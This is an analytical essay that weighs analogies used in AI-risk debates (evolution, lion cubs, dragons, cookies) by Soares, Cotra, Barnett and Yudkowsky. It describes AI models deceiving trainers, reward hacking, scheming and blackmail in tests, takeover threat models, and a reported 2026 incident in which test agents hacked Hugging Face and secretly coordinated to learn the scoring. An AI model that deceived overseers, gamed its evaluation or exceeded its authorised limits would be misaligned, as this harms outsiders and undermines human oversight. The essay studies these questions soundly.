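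By the test in the previous section, nobody has shown that Soares shifted. He drew strong conclusions from evolution in 2022 and 2023, and a stronger one with Yudkowsky in 2025. He never answers a challenge in these texts by saying that evolution was only an illustration. Other people said that on his behalf, and one of them was openly guessing. The post that accuses people of wanting to use evolution as both evidence and illustration doesn't quote anyone switching between the two.

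A different complaint does fit Soares. A commenter in the 2023 thread wrote that criticism of the analogy had been growing for more than two years and that, as far as they knew, no one had offered a principled defence of its continued use. The commenter urged Soares either to drop the analogy or to argue for it. In 2022 Soares had mentioned some objections, including that natural selection "wasn't optimizing very intelligently", and chose not to argue further there. Declining to answer objections leaves the likelihood claim without the support it needs, though it is not the same as retreating from them.

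Some of the critics' objections also address the wrong claim. When the critic in the 2023 thread said that evolution produces only the settings for a mind, not the mind itself, a defender called this a nitpick irrelevant to the analogy's point. The objection is irrelevant if the point is that selecting for something needn't produce a desire for it, but it's highly relevant to Soares's prediction about what trained AIs will care about, which was the subject of the post they were both commenting on.

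## Lion cubs, golden retrievers and Barnett's complaint about analogies

In *Ajeya Cotra accidentally teaching AI to deceive us*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from late March 2023, Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub. She was then a senior research analyst working full-time on AI at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. In January 2024, Matthew Barnett used her comparison as a leading example in a post complaining about analogies in the AI risk debate. Some readers defended her, and another accused Barnett of relying on an unstated analogy himself. This section therefore tests both Cotra and Barnett for shifts between illustration and evidence.

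### What Cotra told her host

Rob Wiblin, the host, had just admitted he finds it very hard to think sensibly about AI. He compared it to working out how an octopus will behave when octopuses don't exist yet and all you can study is their ancestor, the sea snail. He gave several other comparisons, including aliens who announce they are coming to Earth but don't say what they want. Then he asked Cotra whether any other "mental models or analogies" were worth highlighting.

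She repeated an analogy from a podcast about art, which compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be cute and charming, but its mind is alien to yours, and however well you raise it, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". She mentioned stories of primatologists who raised baby chimps at home for years. In these stories, the neighbours loved the chimp and it went along to the grocery store, until one day something frightened it and it killed the person who had raised it.

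With "could", Cotra claimed only a possibility, but she soon went a little further. Wiblin guessed that people who aren't worried about AI picture something like a toaster or, more sympathetically, a tool that somebody designed. "Like Google Maps," said Cotra. She thought this picture was wrong because a person decides what Google Maps should do and writes the code for it, while developers get AI systems out of "a black box search procedure" that also rewards the systems for being creative and understanding their situation. To her this feels "much more like breeding or raising". A few minutes later she said outright that the Google Maps analogy isn't as good as some of the others.

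If training an AI is more like raising an animal than writing a map program, then what happened to people who raised chimps should somewhat inform our guesses about how AIs will behave. So Cotra was using the comparison as modest evidence, and she gave her reason for doing so.

She also acknowledged its limits. Right after criticising Google Maps, she said that analogies are "just going to be really leaky" and that the field desperately needs good empirical tests. More than an hour earlier, she had told Wiblin that no analogy is perfect and that nothing can replace careful experiments. She had also compared humanity to an eight-year-old heir who has to hire an adult to run his trillion-dollar company. When Wiblin asked where that comparison fails, she replied that the boy chooses among fully formed applicants, whereas training changes a single model step by step, so developers might be able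 to steer it.

Cotra's main argument that things may well go wrong doesn't involve animals, so examples of gentle chimpanzees wouldn't refute it, though it may be wrong for other reasons. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task by copying the answers to the tests into its program, and also fudges some financial logs. The developers discover the first trick and penalise it, but they miss the second and go on rewarding it. Cotra suspects that the model would learn a messy mixture of lessons, including which kinds of deception people fail to catch. She called this very unclear and wanted experiments in which people always catch a model's bad behaviour, miss it one time in 10,000, or miss it one time in 100.

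The chimp came up once more when Wiblin doubted that AIs would think in a completely alien way. Cotra largely agreed, saying that a chimp or a lion cub probably understands physical objects much as we do, but we don't share its impulses. Here she uses the animals only to illustrate the idea that a mind can have our concepts without our goals.

### Why not a golden retriever?

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) argues that people consistently mistake analogies for arguments about AI risk, and that speakers often "deliberately" intend them as arguments. He lists ten examples, including Stuart Russell's superior alien species, Geoffrey Hinton's nuclear weapons and Wiblin's octopus. He thinks these analogies tell us almost nothing about how real AIs work but leave people feeling they have a model of one. In his view, this happens whatever the speaker intended, because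 the analogy gives the audience a "detailed-yet-false picture".

Barnett also thinks people pick analogies for the image they evoke. He asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever "would have been equally valid". He says it's hard to know, but that a retriever would plausibly have undermined her thesis. He agrees that the chimpanzee works well if she only wanted to show that misalignment is logically possible, but he sees no strong reason to prefer it if she wanted to show that misalignment is plausible or to offer a mental model of AI.

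Barnett can fairly hold Cotra to the stronger reading, because Wiblin had asked for mental models and she went on to rank the ones they discussed. Barnett's guess about her motive is less well supported. The lion cub analogy came from someone else's podcast, and Cotra brought it up because Wiblin wanted more examples.

Earlier in the interview, Cotra had also told Wiblin that some people think of training as "raising a kid". The kid sometimes gets away with eating candy but usually gets caught, comes to feel that going behind people's backs isn't worth it, and keeps that attitude even when nobody could catch him any more. Cotra contrasted this with the view that a single slip in 10,000 is enough to favour a deceiver, and said that the two views lead to very different estimates of risk. Like Barnett's retriever, the child is a reassuring comparison, and Cotra would probably not have mentioned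 him if she were hiding such comparisons.

In a footnote, Barnett says an analogy can explain a new concept, put a picture in someone's head, or give an example from a reference class, which helps to establish a base rate or build a model. He considers the first two kinds generally bad as arguments, though they may be fine for explaining something or conveying how you see a problem. The third kind is a weak argument until somebody makes it more rigorous, and it is generally misleading if the speaker chose the example selectively. The rigorous method is to search for all the relevant examples, including those that don't fit the preferred image, and see how often the thing in question happened.

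The first two purposes are illustrative and the third is evidential. Oddly, the footnote omits showing that something is possible, which is the only purpose Barnett thinks the chimpanzee analogy serves well.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a later guide to such comparisons, cites Barnett's post on how analogies mislead audiences when people mistake them for "load-bearing warrants". If we treated the chimp analogy as evidence, we should expect AI to attack its keepers, whereas the retriever analogy would lead us to expect lifelong obedience. Which prediction we should accept depends on which animal is similar to AI in the relevant ways.

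### Which animals to count

One reader thought Barnett's retriever was the more selective choice, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and even those took a long time. Barnett replied that researchers don't breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas gradient descent does select AIs for it. He called this difference a huge weakness in the chimp analogy.

Suppose Ruth, from the town meeting, follows Barnett's advice and counts all the relevant cases (the numbers are invented). She finds 50 wild species that people have raised by hand, 40 of them dangerous as adults, and 20 domesticated species, 2 of them dangerous. In total, 42 of the 70 species are dangerous, or 60%. But then she wonders why she is counting species. If she counts individual animals instead, there are so many pet dogs that the figure drops to almost nothing.

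Or she could keep the two groups apart and decide how much each resembles AI training. If she gives the wild species a weight of *w* and the domesticated ones the rest, her estimate of the danger is

0.8*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*)

This comes to 73% when *w* is 0.9, 45% when *w* is 0.5, and 17% when *w* is 0.1. Barnett's method keeps Ruth from leaving out animals she dislikes, but her answer still depends almost entirely on *w*, which she can't find by counting more animals. So the method doesn't settle the argument between Barnett and the reader.

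To choose *w*, she needs to know why the retriever is gentle and the chimp isn't. The reason is presumably that breeders shaped the dog's temperament over many generations, while the chimp's owners tried to train an animal whose impulses were already in place. The retriever is the better comparison if AI training shapes a system's motives, as breeding does to some extent, and the chimp is better if the human feedback at the end of training only changes how an already formed mind behaves.

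Cotra's own remarks give the golden retriever analogy some support. She said making AIs feels like "breeding or raising", and golden retrievers are a product of breeding. Elsewhere in the interview she leaned towards seeing neural networks as more like a faster version of evolution than a slower one of human learning, though she wasn't sure.

But her story about the financial logs also suggests a possible problem with the retriever analogy. A breeder can usually tell which dogs bite. If some dogs bit only when no one was watching, and were otherwise the best behaved in the litter, breeders would choose them and get more dogs like that. Real dogs aren't cunning enough for this to be much of a problem. Cotra worries that AIs will be, because they may understand what their trainers check. So the retriever is good evidence that selection can produce a friendly animal when people can see what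 they are selecting, but much weaker evidence about cases where they can't.

### The defence of the chimpanzee

Chris Leong, commenting under Barnett's post, thought the podcast had handled the chimp analogy pretty well. Cotra brought it up, Wiblin countered with the analogy of a tool, and Leong thought comparing several mental models was exactly what people should do to guard against bias. Leong would also have liked them to discuss a retriever or a child, but acknowledged that there is always more one could discuss.

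Leong also used the chimp analogy for a narrower purpose than Barnett had. Many people think of AIs as children and assume that good parenting will make them moral. The chimp is a reminder that appearances can deceive, since behaving well when young didn't guarantee that it would behave well as an adult.

Barnett accepted the narrow point but asked what evidence there is that appearances actually are deceiving in the case of AI. He claimed only that the question is open and that the chimp analogy doesn't help answer it, not that AIs will be aligned by default. He called the rival picture a weakman because optimists such as Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson don't think of AI as something like Google Maps, so refuting that view proves little. Leong answered that lots of people do think of AI as a tool. Barnett replied that lots of people, including pessimists, think about AI in many inaccurate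 ways.

They were both right, because they had different opponents in mind. Wiblin was speaking about people who aren't troubled by AI at all, and a tool was a fair guess at the comparison they would make. But the chimp can be a better comparison than Google Maps without being a good one. The comparison to a child was harder to beat, and neither Leong nor Barnett mentioned in this exchange that Cotra had described it.

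Leong defended a weaker claim than Cotra made, just as some of Soares's defenders claimed less for human evolution than he did. But nobody has shown that Cotra herself shifted her claim. She doesn't appear in the discussion, and the disclaimers in her interview date from ten months before Barnett's challenge. There is also no record of her later claiming more for the chimp.

Barnett suspected a wider double standard. He said, from what he admitted was unreliable memory, that he gets far more objections on LessWrong when he compares AIs to domesticated animals than he would expect if he compared them to aliens. This seemed irrational to him, since we have plenty of experience with domesticated animals and none with aliens. One commenter argued that the alien comparison makes it clear that we have no idea what is coming, so it is less likely to make anyone overconfident. Barnett replied that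 the word "alien" makes him think of something quite specific, such as a Hollywood species bent on extermination.

The same commenter suggested that people with limited time mostly correct bad arguments when they also disagree with the conclusion, and that wrongly expecting safety would be much worse than wrongly expecting disaster. That may well explain the uneven scrutiny. But it also means a comparison can go unchallenged on LessWrong for years because readers agree with its conclusion, so its popularity there is weak evidence that it's sound.

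### "Born directly into our society"

Near the end of his post, Barnett predicts that AIs will be "born directly into our society", where people will deliberately shape them to fill roles that humans now fill. He expects them to share many of our concepts, because developers train them on our data. He also expects them to be everywhere, helping us, working with us and befriending hundreds of millions of people. He thinks progress will be gradual and oversight will increase dramatically, though he adds that plenty of things could still go wrong.

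Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong contributor, pointed out that Barnett had told people to stop relying on analogies and then immediately used one. Ruthenis argued that words like "born" make readers think of children. Readers then assume that progress will be gradual, because human generations are, and that AIs that spend a lot of time with us will turn out well, because that is how you raise a happy child. Ruthenis tested this by imagining Barnett's sentences after an introduction about incomprehensible minds that had learned from the internet how to manipulate people. After that introduction, it sounds alarming that these minds will be everywhere and offering friendship to millions.

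Barnett answered that he had been upfront about the passage being deliberately evocative and not meant as an argument, and that it stood in its own part of the post. To make this clearer, he added a paragraph just before it that begins "Again: The next section is not an argument."

We can check this by removing the picture and seeing which of his conclusions still hold. His point about the retriever does, as do his complaint that people choose analogies selectively and his main recommendation, to rely on detailed arguments instead. But Barnett also says that the usual analogies give a *false* picture of future AIs, and to know that it's false, you need some idea of what those AIs will be like. The post's only account of that is the passage Ruthenis objected to. Without it, Barnett can still say that the chimpanzee analogy is unsupported, but he has much less basis for saying that it misleads.

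The passage also makes predictions. Barnett calls it a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends and gives reasons, such as consumer demand for AIs that people can trust. In a comment on the post, David Manheim objected that he saw nothing that made the extrapolation straightforward except Barnett's intuitions, and called the result "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Labeling the passage can make clear that its predictions aren't there to support the rest of the post, but Barnett still believes them, so it's fair to ask him why.

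Most of the picture is surprisingly neutral as evidence about whether AIs will be safe. One reader, who likes the comparison with aliens, agreed with all of it except the claim that our engineering will directly determine how AIs behave. If someone who expects alien minds also expects them to be everywhere and to befriend millions, then seeing this happen wouldn't tell us which view is right, because the likelihood ratio would be about 1. The two sides disagree about how far engineers control the result, and the warm words about society and friendship don't bear on that.

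### A label added afterwards

It's fair to call Barnett's new paragraph a clarification, although adding a label after a challenge looks suspicious because someone retreating to the motte would do the same. The paragraph mostly made an existing message more explicit. Before anyone objected, he had already said that his view of the future was only a small part of his argument, and had introduced the picture as a way for readers to "see where I'm coming from".

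The added paragraph slightly overstates how clear he had been. "Small part of my argument" doesn't mean the same as "not an argument", but the word "Again" suggests that he had already said the latter. He announced the addition in the comments, but the post doesn't mark the paragraph as new. Someone who reads the post today and then finds Ruthenis's objection could easily conclude that Ruthenis had ignored a plain warning.

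Barnett (2024) also changed other wording in *Against most AI risk analogies*. He originally wrote that analogies used as arguments are misleading "the majority of the time", and he changed this to "a large fraction of the time". He had called analogies "generally shallow and misleading", and now writes that they "can be". Ruthenis and others had quoted him as saying that we should "stop relying on analogies in the first place", which he changed to "largely stop". He also added the footnote with the three purposes later, and he did mark that as an edit.

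These changes weaken his claims, but he conceded even in the first version that analogies are sometimes useful. Nothing in this exchange shows him returning to the stronger version. He comes closest in his reply about breeding, where he argues at some length that AI training is more like breeding than like raising a wild animal, then says he isn't really asking anyone to use a different analogy. On a generous reading, he was showing that there is a credible alternative to the chimp analogy.

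So neither Cotra nor Barnett fails the test for a shift. But Barnett's own standard is stricter, since he said that analogies give people false pictures whatever the speaker intended. If that's true, Cotra's disclaimers don't excuse her chimp analogy, and his label doesn't excuse his own picture. Her remarks about leaky analogies should count similarly if his label is enough to excuse him, especially as she made them before anyone complained. Barnett gives no evidence of what readers or listeners take away from such comparisons. Whether labels make a difference to them is covered in a later section.

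### Is a hidden analogy worse?

Ruthenis thought Barnett's implicit analogy was worse than an open one. If someone says outright that AIs are like children, readers can see what the claim rests on and start looking for the differences. If the comparison stays implicit, readers may mistake it for a technical argument and feel obliged to answer it in technical terms, which takes longer and misses the source of its appeal. Ruthenis also doubted that anyone can avoid analogies completely, short of communicating in mathematical proofs.

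An unstated analogy is very easy to retreat from, whether or not the author means to take advantage of that. Cotra said "lion cub", so anybody can ask what lion cubs have to do with software. But if a critic lists the differences between AIs and children, Barnett can truthfully reply that he didn't make that comparison, because he never said "child".

On the other hand, a critic who looks for hidden analogies may find one that the author never had in mind. Another commenter on the same post thought Barnett's view would fit a comparison with immigrants who take people's jobs and change the character of society, which is much less reassuring than a comparison with a child. Because Barnett makes his claims about AI directly, readers can check many of them without settling which comparison lies behind them. For example, they can check that developers train language models on human writing. To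 check Cotra's remark about the lion cub, they first have to work out what it implies about AI.

Rewriting the passage in plainer words shows how much it relies on a hidden analogy. In the plainer version, AIs born into our society become products that companies develop and sell to the public, and AIs that provide friendship become programs that hundreds of millions of people use for company. The forecast is unchanged and may well be correct, but it is much less reassuring. The remaining reassurance comes from Barnett's observation that developers already train these systems to be kind and helpful. That is a real reason for optimism, but its strength depends on whether developers can tell kindness from a convincing imitation, the problem Cotra described with the financial logs.

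## The parables of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the Mechanize reply

Cotra's chimpanzee analogy used real animals, but in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI to things they made up. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and the second of the book's three parts is one long story about an AI named Sable that causes human extinction. The fourth chapter, which contains the evolution argument, also includes a conversation of about 800 words between two aliens observing Earth and a story of at least 1,400 words about an imaginary company, Galvanic, training an AI named Mink.

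These word counts come from hostile readers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's case is "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". They published the essay on the company's website in November 2025. Barnett had objected to Cotra's chimpanzee analogy the year before.

An invented comparison can prove less than a real one. One real salesman who lies shows that salesmen can lie, but a fictional one doesn't, because his author could just as easily have made him honest. A made-up event has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence for or against the claim. A story can still explain an idea or help readers see what follows from certain assumptions, but then the conclusion is only as good as those assumptions, which the author could also state directly.

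### What the authors say the stories are for

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the purpose of the Sable story in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement. They write that the scenario "isn't a prediction", that stories "can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot", and that it's worth imagining concretely how the future might go. They also warn against becoming too fixated on one narrative, because even a few plausible choices make any particular path very unlikely. For example, a story that depends on ten independent choices, each 70% likely, has less than a 3% chance of coming true as written.

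Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same place. At some points their story therefore offers several options, "to illustrate that however the story goes, it doesn't lead anywhere good". "Illustrate" is a modest word, but the claim that every path ends badly is very strong. Ten either-or choices would produce 1,024 different stories, and readers see only a few, with endings the writers chose. The Sable story can help readers picture a future in which every path ends badly, but any reason to expect that future has to come from the rest of the book.

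The remark about dry reason is more worrying, because a compelling story can leave readers more confident than the reasons justify. Barnett complained in 2024 that this happens whatever the author intended. The remark may only mean, though, that a concrete scene gets people to consider a danger they would otherwise have dismissed.

In *Resources for Introduction*, the supplement's introductory page, Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain the purpose of the shorter parables. They say only that they wrote the book to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument. For real cases, however, they promise in *Resources for Chapter 10* to discuss "how informative various historical comparisons are", which is a question about evidence.

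Opinions differ on how well the parables explain things. Soares's announcement of the book quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who says that its analogies and parables clarify the subject better than any other book he has read, but authors usually print only favourable blurbs. Publishers Weekly recommended taking the book's warning seriously but found some of the parables less effective than others, according to the encyclopedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier wrote in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that the book was "full of examples that don't quite make sense". Even if an illustration confuses people, the idea it was meant to explain may still be true.

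### Is there an argument without the stories?

Barnett and his co-authors write that it is hard to identify what Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to say, but they state the central thesis in two sentences. In their summary, if developers train future AIs with methods like today's, those AIs will have preferences very different from ours, and once they are more powerful than us they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

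A LessWrong contributor, S.K., republished the essay with comments between its paragraphs. The first comment summarises the book almost chapter by chapter. According to this summary, researchers can't yet read an AI's mind well enough to know why it does one thing rather than another. Its goals will correlate, at best, with whatever training reinforced, and are unlikely to include human flourishing. An AI with such goals would come into conflict with humanity and win, and there is nothing to test a solution on beforehand. None of these claims is a metaphor, though each may be false. S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an "unfortunate quirk" that makes people less receptive to his arguments but doesn't make the arguments less relevant.

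So Barnett and colleagues are wrong that the book is mostly metaphor, but they have a better objection, that it doesn't support these claims with data. A reviewer for Lawfare likewise found the central thesis unproven. In the reviewer's view, it depends on how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

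Several people discussed the demand for data in comments on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so it is "silly" to answer a logical argument by saying there's no empirical evidence. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, the commenter said, that's enough reason to worry that a future AI might do it. This is a fair point, but it shows only that such deception is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. That claim rests on empirical premises about how training works.

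Another commenter, who is fairly convinced by the general case for doom, wished the critics had attacked a stronger version than the book's. Somebody replied that Yudkowsky and Soares took great care over the book and meant it as their most up-to-date statement, so critics can reasonably target it. That seems right for judging Yudkowsky and Soares, but refuting their book would not refute everyone else who worries about AI.

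Other defenders claim much less than the book does. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concerns a review by the philosopher Will MacAskill. In that exchange, a defender reasons that nobody can be more than 90% sure that racing to build superintelligence is safe, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. Another participant answers that this "is not what EY&NS, or the book, is arguing for". As with the evolution analogy, the weaker claim comes from other people, and nobody in these exchanges quotes Yudkowsky or Soares retreating to 10%.

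### Dragons that grow up slowly

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the suggestion that AI might improve slowly enough for us to cope. They ask us to imagine trying to enslave unfriendly dragons. It wouldn't matter much how fast the dragons grew, because once they are mature, "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you".

Barnett and colleagues first reply that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether the speed at which they mature affects how safe people can make them. They then turn to real AI and argue that OpenAI's language models became "dramatically more controllable" from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions.

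Removing the dragons makes it easier to see which reply works. Suppose AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, don't act on them while they are weak, and nobody corrects those goals in the meantime. Then the systems will turn on us once they are strong enough to win, whether that takes two years or twenty. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same argument without dragons in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the supplement. Their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, and they write that it "doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly".

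Pointing out that dragons don't exist doesn't refute this version, because here the dragons only illustrate a conditional claim. It would be a good reply if they were offered as evidence. A better objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the dragons are unfriendly and will stay that way, when the disagreement is about whether that is true of AI.

The reply about GPT models does address the dragon-free version, because it challenges the assumption that nobody corrects the systems' goals in the meantime. If developers can use the time to fix the problem, a slow rise is safer than a fast one. A commenter under *The problem*, a LessWrong post that makes a similar case for doom, thought an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work on near-human AIs before those AIs became obviously superintelligent.

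Let *h* be the chance of disaster if nobody fixes anything, *f* the chance that developers find a fix that passes their tests in time, and *g* the chance that such a fix still works once the systems could defeat us. The chance of disaster is then

*h*(1 − *fg*)

If *h* is 60% and developers have a 30% chance each year of finding a fix (both numbers are invented), *f* comes to about 66% over three years. If any fix that passes the tests is sure to keep working, the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 21%, close to the commenter's threefold reduction. But if a fix has only a 10% chance of continuing to work, the chance of disaster drops only to 56%, and even unlimited time wouldn't get it below 54%.

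The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that developers can find fixes, so *f* isn't zero. It is weaker evidence about *g*, since none of those models could have defeated humanity. It is still some evidence, because methods that worked on one model often had to keep working on a more capable one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a low *g* is that engineers have to solve the problem before the AI can kill us, and then the solution has to work on the first try. The point is clearer in a comment under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than in the dragon analogy. Engineers can learn from failures they observe before the AI can kill us, but after that "failure kills the observer". Even if the transition is gradual, the solution has to work both before and after it.

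The supplement also has a more useful comparison than dragons for how something gradual can end abruptly. If each neutron in a lump of uranium produces slightly less than one further neutron on average, the reaction dies out. If a little more uranium raises that average to slightly more than one, the reaction keeps growing. This real process proves that a small, smooth change can have a sudden, large effect, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. Engineers routinely operate reactors safely near this threshold because they know where it is, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows where the thresholds are for AI.

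Adler's review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another real case. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its engineers hadn't perfectly anticipated the landing conditions, which a spacecraft encounters only when it reaches Mars. This case is enough to show that a design can pass its tests and still fail at the first real attempt. But other probes have landed safely, and an estimate of *g* from space missions has to count them too.

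S.K. answers the point about gradual improvement with AI 2027, a forecast written as a scenario. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds several versions of its AI. Researchers can't read the third version's reasoning, so nobody notices that it has gone wrong, and the problem comes to light only with the fourth. The scenario explains how step-by-step improvement could fail, but it's an odd reply to people who are complaining about fiction, since OpenBrain is as made up as Yudkowsky and Soares's dragons. S.K. also notes that AI 2027 admits the AIs might still reason in mostly honest English, which would make such problems much easier to spot.

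### The colleague's cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares don't find it reassuring that today's chatbots are friendly. Developers trained them "over and over and over" until they said friendly things, so what they say is weak evidence of their goals. The authors add that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of those goals would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them.

Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, and perhaps most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies aren't generous. But nobody sensible believes there is a plot without specific evidence of one.

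This parity argument refutes part of Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning. We can't learn how likely a motive is by counting the possible motives. A person could have a thousand strange motives for sharing cookies, but most people who share them are just being nice. To show that AI is likely to have dangerous goals, Yudkowsky and Soares need to say which goals training tends to produce, as they try to do elsewhere in the book.

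The cookie comparison doesn't address the point about training, however, and most of its force comes from what we already know about colleagues. Suppose that one colleague in ten million is a poisoner, that other colleagues bring cookies on one day in a hundred, and that a poisoner is certain to bring them today. The cookies are then evidence of a poisoner, with a likelihood ratio of 100, but the chance of poison is still only about one in 100,000 because poisoners are so rare. We eat the cookies because we know this from long experience with people.

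We have no such experience with powerful AI. If Ruth, from the town meeting, thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has goals that would be dangerous in a much more capable system, its friendly words give her little reason to change that estimate, because training would produce them either way. A failure to find a plot wouldn't reassure her much either if a plot would be pointless. S.K. notes that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a current model would gain nothing by trying.

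Barnett and his co-authors have evidence beyond the friendly things AI systems say. Millions of people use these systems every day in situations the training data never covered, and often give them new tools. Good behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is better evidence than a trained phrase. Their argument would be stronger without the colleague analogy, because nobody would be tempted to trust a chatbot the way people trust a coworker they know.

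### Enhanced humans, Microsoft and theology

Barnett and colleagues argue that we needn't get everything right on the first try. They imagine people using genetic engineering to make their descendants smarter. After many generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, but people could notice problems and adjust at the many stages along the way.

Enhanced humans of this kind don't exist any more than dragons do, so if nonexistence rules out the dragons, it should rule out this example too. It makes more sense to read both as illustrations, or to read the enhanced humans as a parity argument against the idea that we get only one chance to make something safe if it could eventually defeat us. That idea seems obviously wrong for enhanced humans largely because we expect them to love their parents and feel guilty about murder. S.K. similarly argues that they would be easier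 to align because they would keep most human instincts. If we instead imagine descendants whose motives we can't judge, the intermediate stages are less comforting, and the example becomes almost the same as the dragons.

Barnett and his co-authors use enhanced humans a second time, arguing that because Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, they should presumably also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people. This tests whether Yudkowsky and Soares are consistent, but they can agree with the argument and still deny that AIs will be morally similar to people.

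Microsoft, by contrast, is a real example. Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody can simply switch it off like a tool, but it can't take over the world either, and that AIs will also pass through this middle range of power. The example does prove that such a range exists, and it would refute anyone who thought AI must jump straight from helpless to all-powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares think a very fast jump is fairly likely, but they say their argument doesn't need one.

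Barnett and his co-authors also expect people to observe and correct problems while AIs are in the middle range. The Microsoft example is persuasive here because it draws on what we believe about companies. Microsoft consists of people, who would mostly refuse to help wipe out humanity and might tell a journalist if their boss suggested it. Courts and tax offices also have long experience dealing with companies. Whether we could correct an equally powerful AI depends on whether anything similar would restrain it, and we can't learn that from Microsoft.

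The theology comparison is the only one Barnett and his co-authors define carefully. They mean that Yudkowsky and Soares develop untestable theories about idealised beings that don't exist, support them with long chains of abstract reasoning and ambiguous allegories, and conclude that the end of the world may be near. They don't mean that the two sound religious or are simply wrong.

This definition is helpful, but some of the similarities count for little. Any warning about a machine that hasn't been built is about something that doesn't exist, and any warning of human extinction is about the end of the world. Neither feature makes a warning less likely to be true. The complaint about testing is the serious one, and it would be just as serious without the comparison to theology. The word "theology" mostly brings in the low opinion that many readers have of theology as a way to predict events.

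### Six bad signs and a bicycle

According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear predictions in advance, and when new evidence seems to contradict their theory, they say the theory was compatible with it all along. This is close to accusing them of a motte-and-bailey shift. But the essay doesn't establish whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were always vague, and it doesn't compare a dated early claim with a later one, so the charge is unproven.

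The supplement does offer some evidence about existing systems. It lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including models that schemed and blackmailed in tests, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases are just what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors answer that all the behaviours are rare and distinctly human, including Grok's, since Hitler was human.

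S.K. disagrees about how human these drives are, and mentions a fascination with spirals in several models that nobody has explained well. But whether a drive is human or alien may not be the important question. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay wrote that one superintelligent person with selfish preferences would also be very dangerous. If that's right, showing that Grok's behaviour was human doesn't make it reassuring.

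If Yudkowsky and Soares count a misbehaving AI as evidence for their theory, they must also count the absence of misbehaviour as evidence against it, though the two needn't be equally strong. If a certain kind of misbehaviour has a 2% chance of appearing in a test when the theory is true and a 1% chance when it's false, seeing it doubles the odds that the theory is true. Not seeing it multiplies those odds by 98/99, which is barely noticeable in one test but adds up over hundreds. By the same reasoning, Barnett and his co-authors can't treat uneventful conversations as evidence for their view and then give the bad cases no weight.

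Evidence for a theory also has to favour it over its rivals. A commenter in the same thread objected to crediting MIRI or Yudkowsky with predicting the failures of modern AI, because researchers had noticed such failures long before. In a 1998 experiment, a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. People with no theory of alien drives have expected this sort of behaviour for decades, so another example does little to support that theory in particular.

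### The Hugging Face attack and the model OpenAI held back

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part, and that agents who were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

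Barnett and his co-authors wrote their essay eight months before the attack, so it would be unfair to blame them for not foreseeing it. Neither incident contradicts their statement that people "rarely, if ever" catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, because neither suggests such a plot. They had also named reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, as one of the most plausible future risks. An attack aimed at understanding a scoring system seems closely related to that.

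Their claim about control needs some qualification, because a model may follow users' instructions better than its predecessors and still go beyond what anyone authorised while carrying them out. The attack shows that this can harm outsiders, and the shelved release shows that the problem persisted in a newer model. Neither incident shows how often this happens in ordinary use, and a test of hacking ability encourages hacking in a way that most chatbot questions don't.

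Those unauthorised messages differ from the dragons' nods to each other because the dragons wait until nobody can stop them, whereas these agents acted while people could still catch them and learn from what they had done. This fits Barnett and colleagues' expectation that problems will show up in the middle range, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who also expect failures that people can learn from before the gap. Neither incident would have revealed an AI that was waiting for a better moment.

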